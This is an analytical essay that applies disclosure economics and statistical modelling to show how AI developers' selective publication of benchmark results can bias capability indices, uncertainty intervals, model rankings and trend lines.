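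A private forecast is different because the developer has information that the public lacks, such as internal tests, results from earlier versions of the model, and perhaps a trial run on part of the benchmark. If the true score is near 50%, a trial on 50 randomly chosen tasks measures it with a standard error of about seven percentage points. The typical deviation from the index's prediction is about ten points, so the developer could learn a good deal from even this small trial about whether its model will score below the prediction. It could then cancel the full run and say truthfully that it has no official result to report. Private forecasts are therefore nearly as much of a problem as withheld results. But if the forecast is no better than one outsiders could have made from public scores, the score is missing at random.

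How much a withheld score matters depends on what the public expected. Suppose a developer withholds every score below 50%, and scores follow a bell curve around the public prediction with a standard deviation of ten points.

| Public prediction | Chance that the cell is empty | Expected score if it is empty |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 99.9% | 20% |
| 50% | 50% | 42% |
| 70% | 2.3% | 46% |

An empty cell is most informative where readers had good reason to expect a strong score. When the predicted score is 20%, we learn almost nothing from an empty cell, because the developer would nearly always have withheld the score. When it is 70%, an empty cell is rare but implies a result about 24 points worse than expected.

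That calculation assumes we know why the cell is empty, and normally we don't. In Agarwal and Jain's survey, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 has the highest score on SWE-bench Pro, a hard software engineering test, at 79.2%. They report that Anthropic published no score for it on three other coding benchmarks, DeepSWE, Terminal-Bench 2.1 and Vibe Code Bench. If Anthropic had left these scores out after seeing bad results, the gaps would be very informative. But Agarwal and Jain use the example to argue that selective reporting can make a capable model appear absent from a field in which it is competitive. The gaps are consistent with both explanations.

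### The argument that silence should mean bad news

Readers may be able to solve the problem themselves by assuming the worst about a missing score. Two economists showed in 1981 that, under certain conditions, buyers who assume the worst force sellers to disclose everything. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagines a seller with boxes that hold between zero and 100 apples. The seller knows how many apples are in each box, buyers know that the seller knows, and any label must be true. Buyers can conclude that an unlabeled box is empty, because if it held even three apples, the seller could have labeled it "at least three" and charged more.

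The same logic applies to benchmark scores. Suppose a score is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, and at first only developers with more than 80 publish. The silent ones then average 40, and readers will assume about 40 for each of them. A developer with 70 would do better to publish. Once everyone above 40 has published, the silent developers average 20, so everyone above 20 should publish too. In this process, which economists call unravelling, the best of the silent developers gain by publishing at each stage, until only a developer with a score of zero has no reason to.

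In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) models a salesman who has several pieces of data about a product, a situation closer to that of a developer with many benchmark results. The salesman can conceal any of the data but cannot misreport it. If communication is free and the buyer can detect that something is missing, the buyer assumes the missing data is very unfavourable, so the salesman's best response is to disclose everything.

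The argument is powerful because it relies on neither disclosure laws nor good will. Grossman even assumes that the seller will never deal with the buyer again, and so has no reputation to protect. If the argument applied to AI developers, empty cells would be rare and would nearly always mean a terrible score. But it assumes that the score exists and readers know it does, that publishing is free, that readers can check the claim, and that readers are sceptical.

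Of these, the premise that readers can check the claim holds up fairly well, at least for models that outsiders can use. Grossman means facts that a third party can verify at negligible cost, such as the number of oranges in a box. He excludes a doctor's claim to be the best in the world, because it isn't clear what "best" means. A benchmark score is somewhere in between, because an evaluator can rerun the test, but this costs money and the result depends on settings. A properly sceptical reader would assume that any unstated settings were the most flattering ones, just as Grossman's buyers take "at least six apples" to mean exactly six. That reader would treat a bare "78%" as the best of many attempts, so a developer who had used only one attempt would have good reason to say so.

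Publishing a result that already exists is nearly free in the usual case, since it takes one more row in a table. Where there is a cost, unravelling stops early. Smith, in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, gives the condition for the cut-off T below which firms stay silent when disclosure costs c:

T − c = average of all values below T

If scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, the average score below the threshold T is T/2, so T = 2c. If publishing harms a developer as much as losing five points in readers' eyes (c = 5), developers with scores below 10 stay silent. This exception is small, but it would be larger if publishing the score gave competitors useful information or alarmed a regulator.

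The premise that readers know the score exists is much weaker. Before filtering, the table that Zeng and Papailiopoulos collected had scores in only 7.6% of its cells. A reader who followed Milgrom's buyer and assumed the worst about every empty cell would conclude that nearly every model fails nearly every benchmark. That conclusion would be unjustified, because most of those tests were never run.

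### When readers don't know whether a score exists

In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, Dye (1985) asked why managers withhold information that would affect their firm's share price but not its future earnings. One answer, which Smith sets out in detail, is that investors may not know whether a manager has any information. A manager with nothing to disclose cannot prove it, so investors cannot easily distinguish that manager from one who is withholding bad news.

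We can work out how much cover. Suppose again that scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100. A developer has a score with probability q and has none with probability u = 1 − q. Developers with scores above some threshold T publish, and the rest stay silent. A developer whose score is exactly T must be indifferent between the two, so T has to equal the score that readers assume when they see silence. Some silent developers have no score, and their models would average 50. The others have a score below T, and average T/2. Weighting these by how common they are gives

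T = [u × 50 + q × (T/100) × (T/2)] / [u + q × (T/100)]

which simplifies to

T = 100 × √u / (1 + √u)

| Chance that a developer has a score | Developers stay silent below | Share of developers who are silent | Share of silent developers who are hiding a score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 41 | 71% | 29% |
| 90% | 24 | 32% | 68% |
| 99% | 9 | 10% | 90% |

Even a little doubt about whether a developer has a score lets low scorers withhold theirs. When readers know that 90% of developers have a score, those who score below 24 still stay silent. At 99%, those below 9 do. The threshold is always below the overall average of 50, so developers publish some scores that are worse than average. A missing score lowers readers' estimate of a developer's score, but not to the lowest possible value.

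Readers in this model judge silent developers correctly on average. In the 50% case, they assume a score of 41 for every silent developer. This overrates developers who are hiding a score, who average 21, and underrates those who never ran the test, who would average 50. The two errors cancel. If all readers behaved this way, selective disclosure would mainly harm the developers who really had no result. A public register of planned tests would help these developers and stop the others from passing as untested.

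The model fits AI developers imperfectly because it treats having a score as a matter of luck. A developer decides whether to run a test, and may base that decision on a private forecast of the result. The AI models without a score would then average less than 50. Readers who know that developers behave this way should assume a lower number when a score is missing.

### Whether readers are sceptical enough

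The remaining premise is about psychology. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) tested it in laboratory experiments, reported in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*. In a simple game, a sender chose whether to disclose private information, and a receiver then acted on what the sender had disclosed. The researchers also asked both sides what they believed. Unravelling predicts that senders will disclose voluntarily because receivers will punish silence.

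Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. How much they withheld was strongly related to how they expected receivers to act, and these expectations were accurate on average. Many receivers' actions and stated beliefs showed too little scepticism about what senders had not disclosed, at least without repeated feedback. So senders withheld bad news largely because they correctly expected that many receivers would be too trusting.

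We can add such readers to the earlier example. Suppose every developer has a score, and everyone knows it, but a fraction n of readers take silence to mean an average score of 50. The rest correctly assume T/2. If developers care about the average opinion, the threshold is

T = n × 50 + (1 − n) × T/2, so T = 100n / (1 + n)

Even when everyone knows that the scores exist, developers who score below 20 withhold their scores if a quarter of readers are credulous. The cutoff rises to 33 if half are.

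The feedback condition gives some grounds for optimism. People who follow AI closely see independent results weeks after an announcement, so they can learn which developers' missing scores tend to be poor. A customer who reads one announcement a year doesn't get this feedback.

A capability index that skips empty cells in effect gives the model whatever score its other results predict. A developer who cared only about its ranking on such an index would publish every score above that prediction and withhold every score below it. Developers probably care much more about customers than about any index, but withholding results that would disappoint customers still biases the index if those results also tend to fall below the prediction.

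Developers sometimes publish results that make them look bad. Sarvam AI reported that Sarvam-105B scored 11.2% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions. Agarwal and Jain list 46.0% on the same test for Inkling, a model from the American company Thinking Machines Lab. Sarvam AI also reported 49.5% on BrowseComp, a test of finding information on the web, where the best model in Agarwal and Jain's survey scored 91.2%. Smith notes that company managers also often disclose bad news, which simple disclosure models don't explain. He suggests that they may want a reputation for openness or fear lawsuits. Another possible explanation for Sarvam AI is that its readers don't consider these scores bad, since no other Indian developer in the survey has a reported score on either test.

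### Which way the selection runs

So far the withheld scores have been low, but high scores can also be missing not at random. The term applies whenever publication depends on the missing score, and developers may sometimes prefer a low score to a high one.

Developers may have reason to withhold high scores on tests of dangerous abilities. A high coding score helps to sell a model, but a high score on a test of hacking or weapons knowledge may lead to calls for restrictions, or oblige the company to add safeguards before release. A developer that withheld such a score would make its model look less capable than it is. Suppose the public prediction is 60% on both a coding test and a hacking test, with a standard deviation of ten points. If developers publish only coding scores above the prediction and only hacking scores below it, the published scores will average 68% for coding and 52% for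 hacking. The two errors might roughly cancel in an overall index, but anyone who compared the models' coding with their hacking would overestimate the difference by 16 points.

The public record doesn't clearly support this story. Of the four leading models that Agarwal and Jain surveyed, only OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 have reported cybersecurity scores, and those scores are high. GPT-5.6 Sol has 83.6% on CyberGym and 93% on CVE-Bench, which both test the ability to find or exploit software vulnerabilities, and each model has about 70% on a third test, ExploitBench. Their developers were evidently willing to publish high scores on a dangerous ability. They may see the scores as a selling point, since customers who defend networks need the same skills, or they may publish such results whether high or low. Moonshot AI and Alibaba, which made the other two models, reported none.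 Their models may have scored low, scored high or not been tested.

The question matters for the Epoch Capabilities Index because the index takes its scores on Cybench, a hacking benchmark, from developers. Selective reporting will push estimates up if developers treat Cybench as a selling point, and down if they treat it as a warning.

The direction of selection is hard to estimate from data. Howe (2026), in *Heckman-Corrected Epistemic Uncertainty*, used an archive of Papers with Code, a website that collected results from machine-learning papers, to estimate the correlation between the unexplained part of a score and the unexplained part of the decision to report it. A positive value means that researchers tend to report results that are better than predicted. The estimate was 0.87 for reporting on ImageNet-ReaL, a relabelled version of the ImageNet image-recognition test, but −0.90 for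 machine translation. Taken literally, the second figure means that translation researchers preferred to publish their disappointing results, which is hard to believe. In 8 of the 13 fits the estimate reached 1 or −1, a sign that the method had failed. Howe presents the estimates as a warning about method rather than a measurement, and they should not change anyone's view about whether developers favour reporting their better or worse results.

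An analyst correcting an index therefore cannot apply the same adjustment to every missing score. The right adjustment may be upward or downward depending on the benchmark, the developer, and even whether a company left out a score for its own model or for a rival's.

### What would make developers' choices harmless

An index can be accurate without every score being published, as long as models with the same visible scores would do equally well on a benchmark, on average, whether or not their results on it were published. A developer could guarantee this for its own models by choosing benchmarks before anyone at the company had seen relevant results, then publishing every score on them. The condition would also hold if developers left out benchmarks only for reasons unrelated to the hidden results, such as price or saturation, or if they could predict those results no better than the public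 could.

Most missing scores probably have mundane explanations, but developers very likely omit some because of what they privately know about how their models perform. Meta could choose among 27 private variants on Chatbot Arena, and companies that select between variants probably sometimes choose which benchmarks to report in the same way.

Even if every missing score were missing at random, the index could still be biased if its model of the scores were wrong. Suppose a developer's models are good with text and poor with images, and the published scores show this. If the developer skips a new image benchmark for that reason, the score is missing at random, because the published scores predict a poor result. But an index that assigns each model a single ability averages over text and images, so it predicts a middling score on the new benchmark and rates the model higher than it would if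 the developer had published the result. Ho and colleagues found that benchmarks rank models only slightly less consistently across categories than within them, which suggests that this problem is usually modest. It is likely to be worst for models with unusual strengths and weaknesses.

Developers' choices would also do little harm if other people filled most of the cells, which is the protection that Epoch AI relies on.

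Published scores alone cannot show whether the main condition holds. In the example with twenty models, the five weaker models without a B score might have scored 20 or 40, and we can only find out by running the test on them.

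## How selective publication shifts estimated abilities

Outsiders can calculate how far a given amount of withholding would move a model on a capability index, even though they can't see the withheld scores. The size of the shift depends on how much the model's performance varies between benchmarks, how closely the developer's choice of which scores to publish follows that variation, and whether other developers also publish selectively.

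### The bias for a single model

Suppose first that we know the difficulty and slope of every benchmark. We can then run the curve backwards to convert each published score into an implied ability, which is the model's true ability plus its deviation on that benchmark, measured in ability points. If every benchmark counts equally, the estimated ability is the average of these implied abilities, and its error is the average deviation among the published scores. Positive and negative deviations tend to cancel when a developer publishes every score, but the average deviation is positive when it leaves out disappointing results.

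To calculate that average, let u stand for how inclined the developer is to publish a particular result, scaled so that it follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The developer publishes when u is above some cut-off. Part of the inclination comes from how good the result is, and part from other considerations, such as what customers ask about. We can then write

deviation = r × s × u + remainder

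Here s is the standard deviation of the model's deviations in ability points, and r is the correlation between the deviation and the inclination to publish. If r is 0, the result plays no part in the choice, and if r is 1, nothing else does. The remainder is unrelated to u, so it averages zero among the published results, just as it does among all results. Only the average of u changes. For a bell curve, the average of everything above a cut-off is the height of the curve at the cut-off divided by the area above it, which gives

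average published deviation = r × s × φ(z) / Φ(z)

Φ(z) is the area under the standard normal curve above the cut-off at −z, and φ(z) is the curve's height at that cut-off. The value of z is set so that the area equals the share of results the developer publishes.

If s = 5, r = 0.5 and the developer publishes half its results, then z is 0, the height is 0.399 and the area is 0.5. The ratio of height to area is 0.80, so the model's estimated ability is 0.5 × 5 × 0.80 = 2.0 points too high. If the developer publishes only a fifth of its results, the ratio rises to 1.40 and the bias to 3.5 points.

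| Share published | φ(z)/Φ(z) | Bias if s = 5, r = 0.5 | Bias if s = 5, r = 1 | Bias if s = 2, r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.35 | 0.9 | 1.7 | 0.3 |
| 50% | 0.80 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 0.8 |
| 20% | 1.40 | 3.5 | 7.0 | 1.4 |
| 10% | 1.75 | 4.4 | 8.8 | 1.8 |

The share in the first column covers only results that the developer had, or could have had, and chose between. So even if a score table is 80% empty, not every developer necessarily belongs in the 20% row.

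Nobody has a good estimate of r, but the 50-task trial run in the previous section suggests a plausible range. The trial had an error of about seven percentage points, compared with typical deviations of about ten. If the developer decides purely on how far the trial result is above or below the public prediction, r is 10/√(10² + 7²), or 0.82. If cost, customers and other considerations matter as much as the trial result, r falls to 0.58. A value of 0.5 therefore describes a developer that looks at its results but often decides for other reasons.

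### How many ability points a deviation is worth

The other input, s, is easier to pin down. To convert a deviation in score into ability points, we divide it by the steepness of the benchmark's curve at that point:

steepness = slope × expected score × (1 − expected score)

WeirdML has a slope of 0.08, so at an expected score of 50%, the expected score rises by 0.02 per point of ability. The typical deviation of 0.1 therefore corresponds to 0.1/0.02, or 5 points of ability. On ARC-AGI, it corresponds to only about 2 points.

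So s = 5 fits a benchmark with a shallow slope, and a typical value across an index may be lower. The blog post *A benchmark is a sensor* makes the same conversion, using the noise in each benchmark's scores. In its example, a score of 50% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath gives a model's ability to within 0.75 points. With s = 0.75 and r = 0.5, withholding half the results on benchmarks like this would raise the estimated ability by only 0.3 points.

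Two other considerations raise s. The fit adjusts 253 parameters to match 1,324 scores, which makes the deviations look smaller than they are. The usual correction raises the typical deviation from 9.9 to 11 percentage points, and s from about 5 to 5.5. s is also larger near the ends of the curve. At an expected score of 90% on the shallow benchmark, the index's noise formula lowers the typical deviation from ten percentage points to six, but the steepness falls proportionally more, to 0.0072, so s rises to 8.3.

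The formula also assumes that deviations follow a bell curve. Ho and colleagues checked this for the residuals of their fit, which were consistent with a bell curve on one standard test but not on three others. A different shape would change the numbers in the table, but selecting good results would still produce a positive average deviation.

Equal weighting is also a simplification, because Epoch AI gives more weight to the most informative benchmarks, where deviations are small in ability points. Suppose a developer publishes half its results, with r = 0.5, on two kinds of benchmark, one with s = 5 and the other with s = 2. The average published deviations are 2.0 and 0.8 points, so the bias is 1.4 points with equal weights. If weights are proportional to 1/s², as they roughly are in a fit that accounts for noise, the second kind gets 86% of the weight and the bias falls to 1.0 points.

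### Picking the best results from a list

A developer may instead run a fixed list of benchmarks and publish the best few. If a model has ten results whose deviations follow a bell curve with s = 5, the five best have average deviations of 7.7, 5.0, 3.3, 1.9 and 0.6 points. Publishing those five raises the model's estimated ability by their mean, 3.7 points. That is slightly less than the 4.0 points in the table for r = 1 with half the results published, because the developer must publish five results even when only three or four are above the prediction.

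This calculation treats the ten deviations as independent, although real deviations are correlated among related benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* re-estimates each model's ability from benchmarks in a single field, such as mathematics, while keeping the difficulties and slopes from the general index. Its documentation gives the example of a model that scores 160 on mathematics benchmarks and 155 overall. If that model's developer published only mathematics results, the model's score on the general index would be about five points too high.

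Some of these patterns are stable enough that a developer could know them before running a test. According to Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026), most generations of Anthropic's Claude models have done better on software engineering benchmarks, and worse on mathematics benchmarks, than their general index values predict, though the mathematics gap was under one point for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* found a similar pattern across models. After general capability, the scores had a second, much smaller component that was only borderline significant and corresponded roughly to being good at agentic tasks and bad at vision and mathematics.

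A developer gains less from picking its best results when benchmarks fall into groups that deviate together. If the ten benchmarks formed two groups of five, with identical deviations within each group, the developer could do no better than publish the stronger group, and its expected gain would be 2.8 points instead of 3.7. But the error would be harder to spot, because five coding scores that agree look like solid evidence of high ability.

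### When every developer selects

So far we have assumed that the benchmarks' difficulties are known. In practice, the index estimates them from the same published scores, so one developer's choices about which scores to publish can affect the ratings of other developers' models.

For a model m and a benchmark b, converting the published score into ability points gives

published gap = ability(m) − difficulty(b) + deviation(m, b)

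If model m's published deviations average k(m), we can rewrite this as

published gap = [ability(m) + k(m)] − difficulty(b) + a remainder that averages zero

The fit sees only the left-hand side. It can't separate a model's ability from its average published deviation, so it estimates their sum.

Now suppose every developer selects to the same extent, so that k is 4 for every model. Then

[ability(m) + 4] − difficulty(b) = ability(m) − [difficulty(b) − 4]

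Adding 4 to every ability has the same effect as subtracting 4 from every difficulty. Once the anchor models are back at 130 and 150, every benchmark's estimated difficulty is four points too low, but the estimated abilities are correct, so comparisons between models are unaffected.

Errors in estimated difficulty matter only to someone who uses the difficulties to predict scores. If every ARC-AGI score had come from equally selective developers, the benchmark's estimated difficulty would be 141.4 instead of 145.4. The curve would then predict a score of 86% for a new model of ability 150, whose expected score is actually 72%.

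A simulation gives some support to this result. In *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models*, Qu, Heng and colleagues (2026) generated right and wrong answers from 1,000 simulated models on 1,000 questions. They then deleted every wrong answer to a randomly chosen set of questions, so that the data were missing not at random. Their method still recovered the ranking of the models' abilities well. But they applied the same deletion rule to every model and kept all the answers to the other questions, so the simulation doesn't show what happens when some developers delete wrong answers and others don't.

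### When one developer publishes everything

Selective publication is much less benign when developers differ in how selectively they publish. Suppose one developer publishes all its results, while the others publish results with deviations averaging +4. The fit then overestimates the other developers' models by four points but estimates the first developer's model correctly, so that model's score is four points too low relative to the rest.

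The choice of anchors determines where the error appears. With a lower anchor A and an upper anchor B whose true abilities are 130 and 150, the index reports

reported ability = 130 + 20 × [ability(m) + k(m) − 130 − k(A)] / [20 + k(B) − k(A)]

The table applies this to two models with a true ability of 160.

| | Both anchors selective | Neither anchor selective | Only the upper anchor selective |
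|---|---|---|---|
| Lower anchor (true ability 130) | 130 | 130 | 130 |
| Upper anchor (true ability 150) | 150 | 150 | 150 |
| Selective developer's model (160) | 160 | 164 | 158.3 |
| Candid developer's model (160) | 156 | 160 | 155 |

If both anchors come from selective developers, the index underrates the candid developer by four points and gives every other model the right value. Someone who checked the index against a few well-known models would find nothing wrong. If neither anchor comes from a selective developer, the index instead overrates the selective developers' models by four points.

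In the last column, only the upper anchor is inflated, so the fit puts the anchors 24 points apart and the index rescales that distance back to 20. This shrinks every gap on the scale by a sixth, which also changes how fast ability appears to grow over time.

Ho and colleagues tried different anchor benchmarks and found that estimated abilities changed very little, which suggests that chance errors in any one anchor have little effect. But changing the anchors only shifts or stretches the whole scale, so it can't correct the order of the models.

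The same algebra applies to anything that raises one group's scores relative to another's. Epoch AI says there is some evidence that developers of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, optimise for benchmarks more aggressively, and that the gap between open and proprietary models could therefore be understated. In the formula, open-weight models would have a higher k, even if their developers withheld no results.

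### Why the uncertainty intervals come out too short

Selection also makes the published scores look more consistent than they are. If a developer publishes only results above the prediction, readers see the upper half of the bell curve, which is narrower than the whole. The standard deviation of the published deviations is

s × √(1 − r² × λ × (λ + z)), where λ = φ(z)/Φ(z)

With r = 1 and half the results published, λ is 0.80, z is 0, and the visible spread is 60% of the true spread. An analyst who estimates the noise from the published scores will conclude that benchmarks measure ability more precisely than they do.

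With r = 0.5, the visible spread is still 92% of the true spread, even though the average has moved by two points. Moderate selection is therefore hard to detect from the spread of the scores. The next table shows how often an ordinary 90% interval would contain the true ability when s = 5, half the results are published, and the difficulties are known.

| Correlation r | Published scores | Bias | 90% interval | How often it contains the true ability |
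|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 0 | ±3.7 | 90% |
| 0.5 | 5 | 2.0 | ±3.4 | 74% |
| 0.5 | 20 | 2.0 | ±1.7 | 38% |
| 1 | 5 | 4.0 | ±2.2 | under 10% |

The third row is the most worrying because publishing more scores narrows the interval but doesn't reduce the bias if the developer still publishes half of its scores. A model with many published scores can therefore have a more misleading interval than one with few.

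How much this affects a real index depends on how the index estimates noise. The current Epoch Capabilities Index estimates one noise level per benchmark from all the models' scores, so a single selective developer would barely shorten its own interval, but many selective developers on the same benchmark would shorten everyone's. The domain-specific versions are more vulnerable because Epoch AI builds their intervals partly by resampling each model's own observed results. A developer that published only consistent, flattering scores would get a shorter interval for its own model, since unpublished scores can't be resampled.

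In the data that Epoch AI used on 1 September 2026, the four highest-rated models were Claude Fable 5 (162.5), GPT-5.5 Pro (161.7), Claude Opus 5 (161.6) and GPT-5.6 Sol (161.1). Each had a 90% interval of roughly three points either way. A two-point bias would fit inside any of these intervals, but it is larger than the 1.4-point gap between first and fourth place. The intervals are wide enough that the order of these models is already uncertain, but they don't account for the possibility that one model's error has a predictable direction.

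### The minimum number of scores

Index makers' rules about which scores count also interact with developers' choices about which scores to publish. Epoch AI requires a model to have scores on at least four benchmarks, and counts only scores between 10% and 90% toward that minimum, after adjusting for random guessing and known errors in the benchmark. Once a model qualifies, the index uses all its scores.

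The rule drops the most sparsely reported models, which are the most open to bias. Publishing only the best of ten results would gain a developer 7.7 points on average with s = 5. Under the rule, such a model gets no index value, which is better than a badly inflated one. Because scores must be between 10% and 90%, a developer also can't qualify with a few old tests on which its model gets 97%.

However, a developer that publishes the best four of ten results meets the four-benchmark minimum and still gains 4.5 points. The domain-specific indices require only two informative scores, and publishing the best two of ten would add more than six points. Ho and colleagues, who also required at least four benchmarks per model, found that a looser requirement left most estimated abilities similar but produced more outliers, both well above and well below what they expected. The high outliers are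 consistent with models having a few flattering scores, though chance alone would produce outliers in both directions.

The 10% limit can cause a small bias of its own. A weak model might have three scores near 50% and an expected score of exactly 10% on a fourth benchmark. The index includes the model if it happens to score above 10% on the fourth and drops it if it scores below, so the estimated abilities of included models like this are slightly inflated. The effect is less than one point in this example, because a score near 10% has little weight. The bias reverses at the other end of the scale, where a strong model might qualify only because it scored 89% instead of 91%.

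Under this rule, a developer can also keep a model off the index by publishing very few scores, if nobody else tests it. Epoch AI tries to find more scores for such models.

### Taking the best of several settings

The Epoch index uses a model's highest score across settings, as Ho and colleagues did in the 2025 version. Epoch AI combines results only for models with the same name and release date, so scores from a later version of GPT-4o don't count toward an earlier one.

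If five settings are equally good and the run-to-run standard deviation is two percentage points, the highest of the five scores will average 2.3 percentage points above the true score through luck alone. That is equivalent to 1.2 ability points on a benchmark with WeirdML's slope and 0.4 on one with ARC-AGI's.

If evaluators tried five settings for every model, this bonus would be the same for all of them, and the difficulty estimates would absorb it as they do any shared bias. A model tested at only one setting would come out up to 1.2 points too low, and possibly much lower if that setting wasn't its best. For example, if an untried high-effort setting would have added ten percentage points, the model's estimated ability would be five points too low on the shallow benchmark.

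Ho and colleagues limited how far developers and others could exploit the rule by excluding software agents built specially for SWE-bench Verified. They did this partly because models heavily optimised for one benchmark would get unrepresentative ability estimates.

### How much independent testing dilutes the bias

An obvious objection to these calculations is the one Epoch AI relies on, that independent scores dilute the bias. With equal weights, the size of the reduction is simple to calculate:

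bias = k × share of the model's scores that its developer selected

If the scores a developer chooses to publish have deviations averaging +4 points, and half of the model's scores are independent, the bias falls from 4 points to 2. With the same average deviation, the bias is 0.3 points for a model with one developer-reported score out of twelve, and 3 points for an older model with six out of eight.

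The objection is therefore largely right for recent models on the Epoch index, because they probably have few developer-reported scores. But dilution doesn't change which models the remaining error affects. Each benchmark on Epoch AI's list has a single type of source, so selective scores are concentrated in a few benchmarks. Suppose every model has one score on an independently run benchmark and one on a developer-reported benchmark, and selective publication raises the second score by four points for every developer except the candid one. The fit can match the raised scores by estimating the second benchmark to be four points easier than it is, and it then rates all the selective models correctly. The candid developer's first score implies the right ability, but its second implies one four points too low, so its model is rated two points too low. The rating would have been right if the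 developer had published nothing on the second benchmark.

When selection makes a benchmark's scores look more consistent, a fit that estimates noise from the data gives that benchmark more weight, which can weaken the dilution further. At r = 1 with half the results published, the apparent variance is 36% of the true variance, so the benchmark gets about 2.75 times the weight it should have. In the example with two scores, the selective benchmark would have 73% of the weight instead of half, and the candid developer's model would be estimated 2.9 points too low. The 2025 version of the index doesn't have this problem, because its least-squares fit doesn't estimate a separate noise level for each benchmark.

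These calculations assume the worst plausible case, in which almost all developers select purely on results. With r = 0.5, the two-point error in the half-independent row falls to one point. The older models that depend most on developers' reports often have wide intervals anyway. For example, the 90% interval for Meta's Llama 2-70B ran from 106.0 to 117.5 in the September data.

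## How selective publication shifts trend lines

A trend line on a capability index shows how fast estimated ability rises, so what matters is whether the bias is growing, not how large it is. If published scores overstate every leading model by four points, the whole line sits four points too high but its slope is right. In general,

reported growth per year = true growth per year + change in bias per year

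Developers could publish very selectively for years without affecting the trend, as long as they were equally selective throughout. If they became more selective over time, the trend line would overstate growth.

In the bias formula, r is the correlation between results and publication, and s is the typical deviation in ability points. Suppose r × s is 3 points, and developers go from publishing 80% of their results to 40% over three years. The bias then grows from 1.05 points to 2.90, which adds about 1.85 points to apparent progress, or about 0.6 points a year.

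The Epoch Capabilities Index is growing about thirty times as fast. It rose 24 points in the 15 months between GPT-5 (150) in August 2025 and Claude Fable 5.2 (174) in November 2026, or roughly 19 points a year. Measured from Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which Epoch AI scored at 154 in November 2025, the rise is about 20 points a year. These rates are differences between pairs of models, not fitted slopes, but they are close enough for a comparison.

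| Change over three years | Bias at start | Bias at end | False growth per year | Share of 19 points a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% published throughout, r × s = 3 | 2.9 | 2.9 | 0 | 0% |
| 80% falls to 40%, r × s = 3 | 1.05 | 2.9 | 0.6 | 3% |
| 80% falls to 10%, r × s = 3 | 1.05 | 5.3 | 1.4 | 7% |
| 80% falls to 10%, r × s = 5 | 1.75 | 8.8 | 2.3 | 12% |
| 40% rises to 80%, r × s = 3 | 2.9 | 1.05 | −0.6 | −3% |

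Even in the fourth row, where developers go from publishing nearly everything to publishing only their best tenth, selective publication accounts for only an eighth of the growth. These figures assume that developers chose all the scores, and they would be smaller if some scores came from independent evaluations.

Epoch AI's scale completely hides some kinds of drift. Epoch AI fixes the scores of two anchor models, so the index rises by 20 points between June 2024 and August 2025 however much capabilities actually improved. If selectivity had grown at a steady rate before, during and after those 14 months, the rescaling would hide its effect on the trend line. Epoch AI warns that only relative changes in the index's slope are meaningful, not absolute slopes. The claim most vulnerable to selective publication is therefore that progress has sped up or slowed down.

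### Why close rankings are more exposed

At a rate of 19 points a year, the 1.4-point gap between first and fourth place in the September 2026 data is less than a month of progress. A developer that published all its scores while its rivals inflated theirs by four points could easily fall from first place to fourth, but someone plotting the trend would place its model only two and a half months behind its true position.

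An error of a given size also matters less over a long trend, because the total change is larger. The top of the index rose by 44 points between June 2024 and November 2026, so a four-point error at one end would change the measured growth by 9%. A trend line also draws on models from several developers, whose reporting biases partly cancel, whereas a comparison of two models includes the full difference between their biases.

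### What would distort the trend

A sudden change in reporting practice distorts a trend line more than a gradual one. If the bias jumps by 1.85 points halfway through a three-year period with evenly spaced models, a straight line fitted to those years is 0.9 points a year too steep, compared with 0.6 for the gradual drift. A line fitted to one year centred on the jump is 2.8 points a year too steep, which is 15% of current growth. If a new rule instead forced every developer to publish all its results, and the bias fell from 2.9 points to zero, a one-year line centred on that date would show growth more than four points a year too slow, and a reader might conclude that AI progress had stalled.

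New benchmarks can create false growth even when selectivity stays the same. A developer might launch one model a year, each with a new benchmark on which that model scores four points higher than its overall ability predicts. The developer also runs last year's model on the new benchmark, and it scores exactly as predicted. If that benchmark is the only link between the two models, the fit overestimates the gap between them by four points. The error grows by four points with each launch, so the third model's estimate is eight points too high and the fourth's is twelve. The constant-bias argument fails here because each model's deviation is four points on its own benchmark and zero on its successor's.

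Baack and colleagues found that developers do promote their own benchmarks, so this effect is possible. But the figure of four points a year applies when nothing else connects the models, and Epoch AI's own runs and outside leaderboards connect many of them. A developer's benchmark also doesn't necessarily favour the developer's own model.

A trend line is also vulnerable at its newest end, where there has been the least time for independent testing. If a line is fitted to eight record-setting models spaced evenly over two years, and the newest is rated three points too high because most of its early scores come from its own announcement, the line will be about 0.9 points a year too steep. Independent results will probably correct that model's score within months, but by then a newer model will be at the end of the line.

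### The acceleration of 2024

In their 2025 paper, Ho and colleagues estimated that the best models were improving by 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67), or about 13 points a year on the current index. They then fitted two joined straight lines, estimating from the data where the lines met. The best fit put the break in spring 2024 (April in the text, March in a figure caption), when growth rose from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year, or from about 8 index points to about 16. This was an increase by a factor of 1.95, just below the factor of 2 they had set as their threshold for detecting an acceleration.

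Ho and colleagues tested the procedure for detecting such breaks on artificial data in which they knew whether ability growth had accelerated. When growth doubled, the procedure usually detected the change within two to three months at moderate noise. When growth did not accelerate, it still reported an acceleration in 38% of cases on average, and in 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the length of the series. At the average rate, even a detector that never missed a real acceleration would report one only 2.6 times as often when growth had accelerated as when it hadn't. Ho and colleagues therefore recommend using the procedure to flag periods worth investigating.

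The simulations don't test selective publication, because they gave each artificial model scores on a random quarter of the benchmarks and dropped only scores too close to 0% or 100%. The paper's check on real data, which refits the trend on random subsets of benchmarks, has the same limitation. The false-alarm rate could be higher than 38% if developers' selectivity changed during the series.

Selective publication is still a poor explanation for the whole 2024 break. To raise the trend from 8 points a year to 16, the bias would have to grow by 8 points a year for about a year and a half, or 12 points in total. That is more than the 8.8-point bias of a developer that publishes only the best tenth of its results, selected purely by score.

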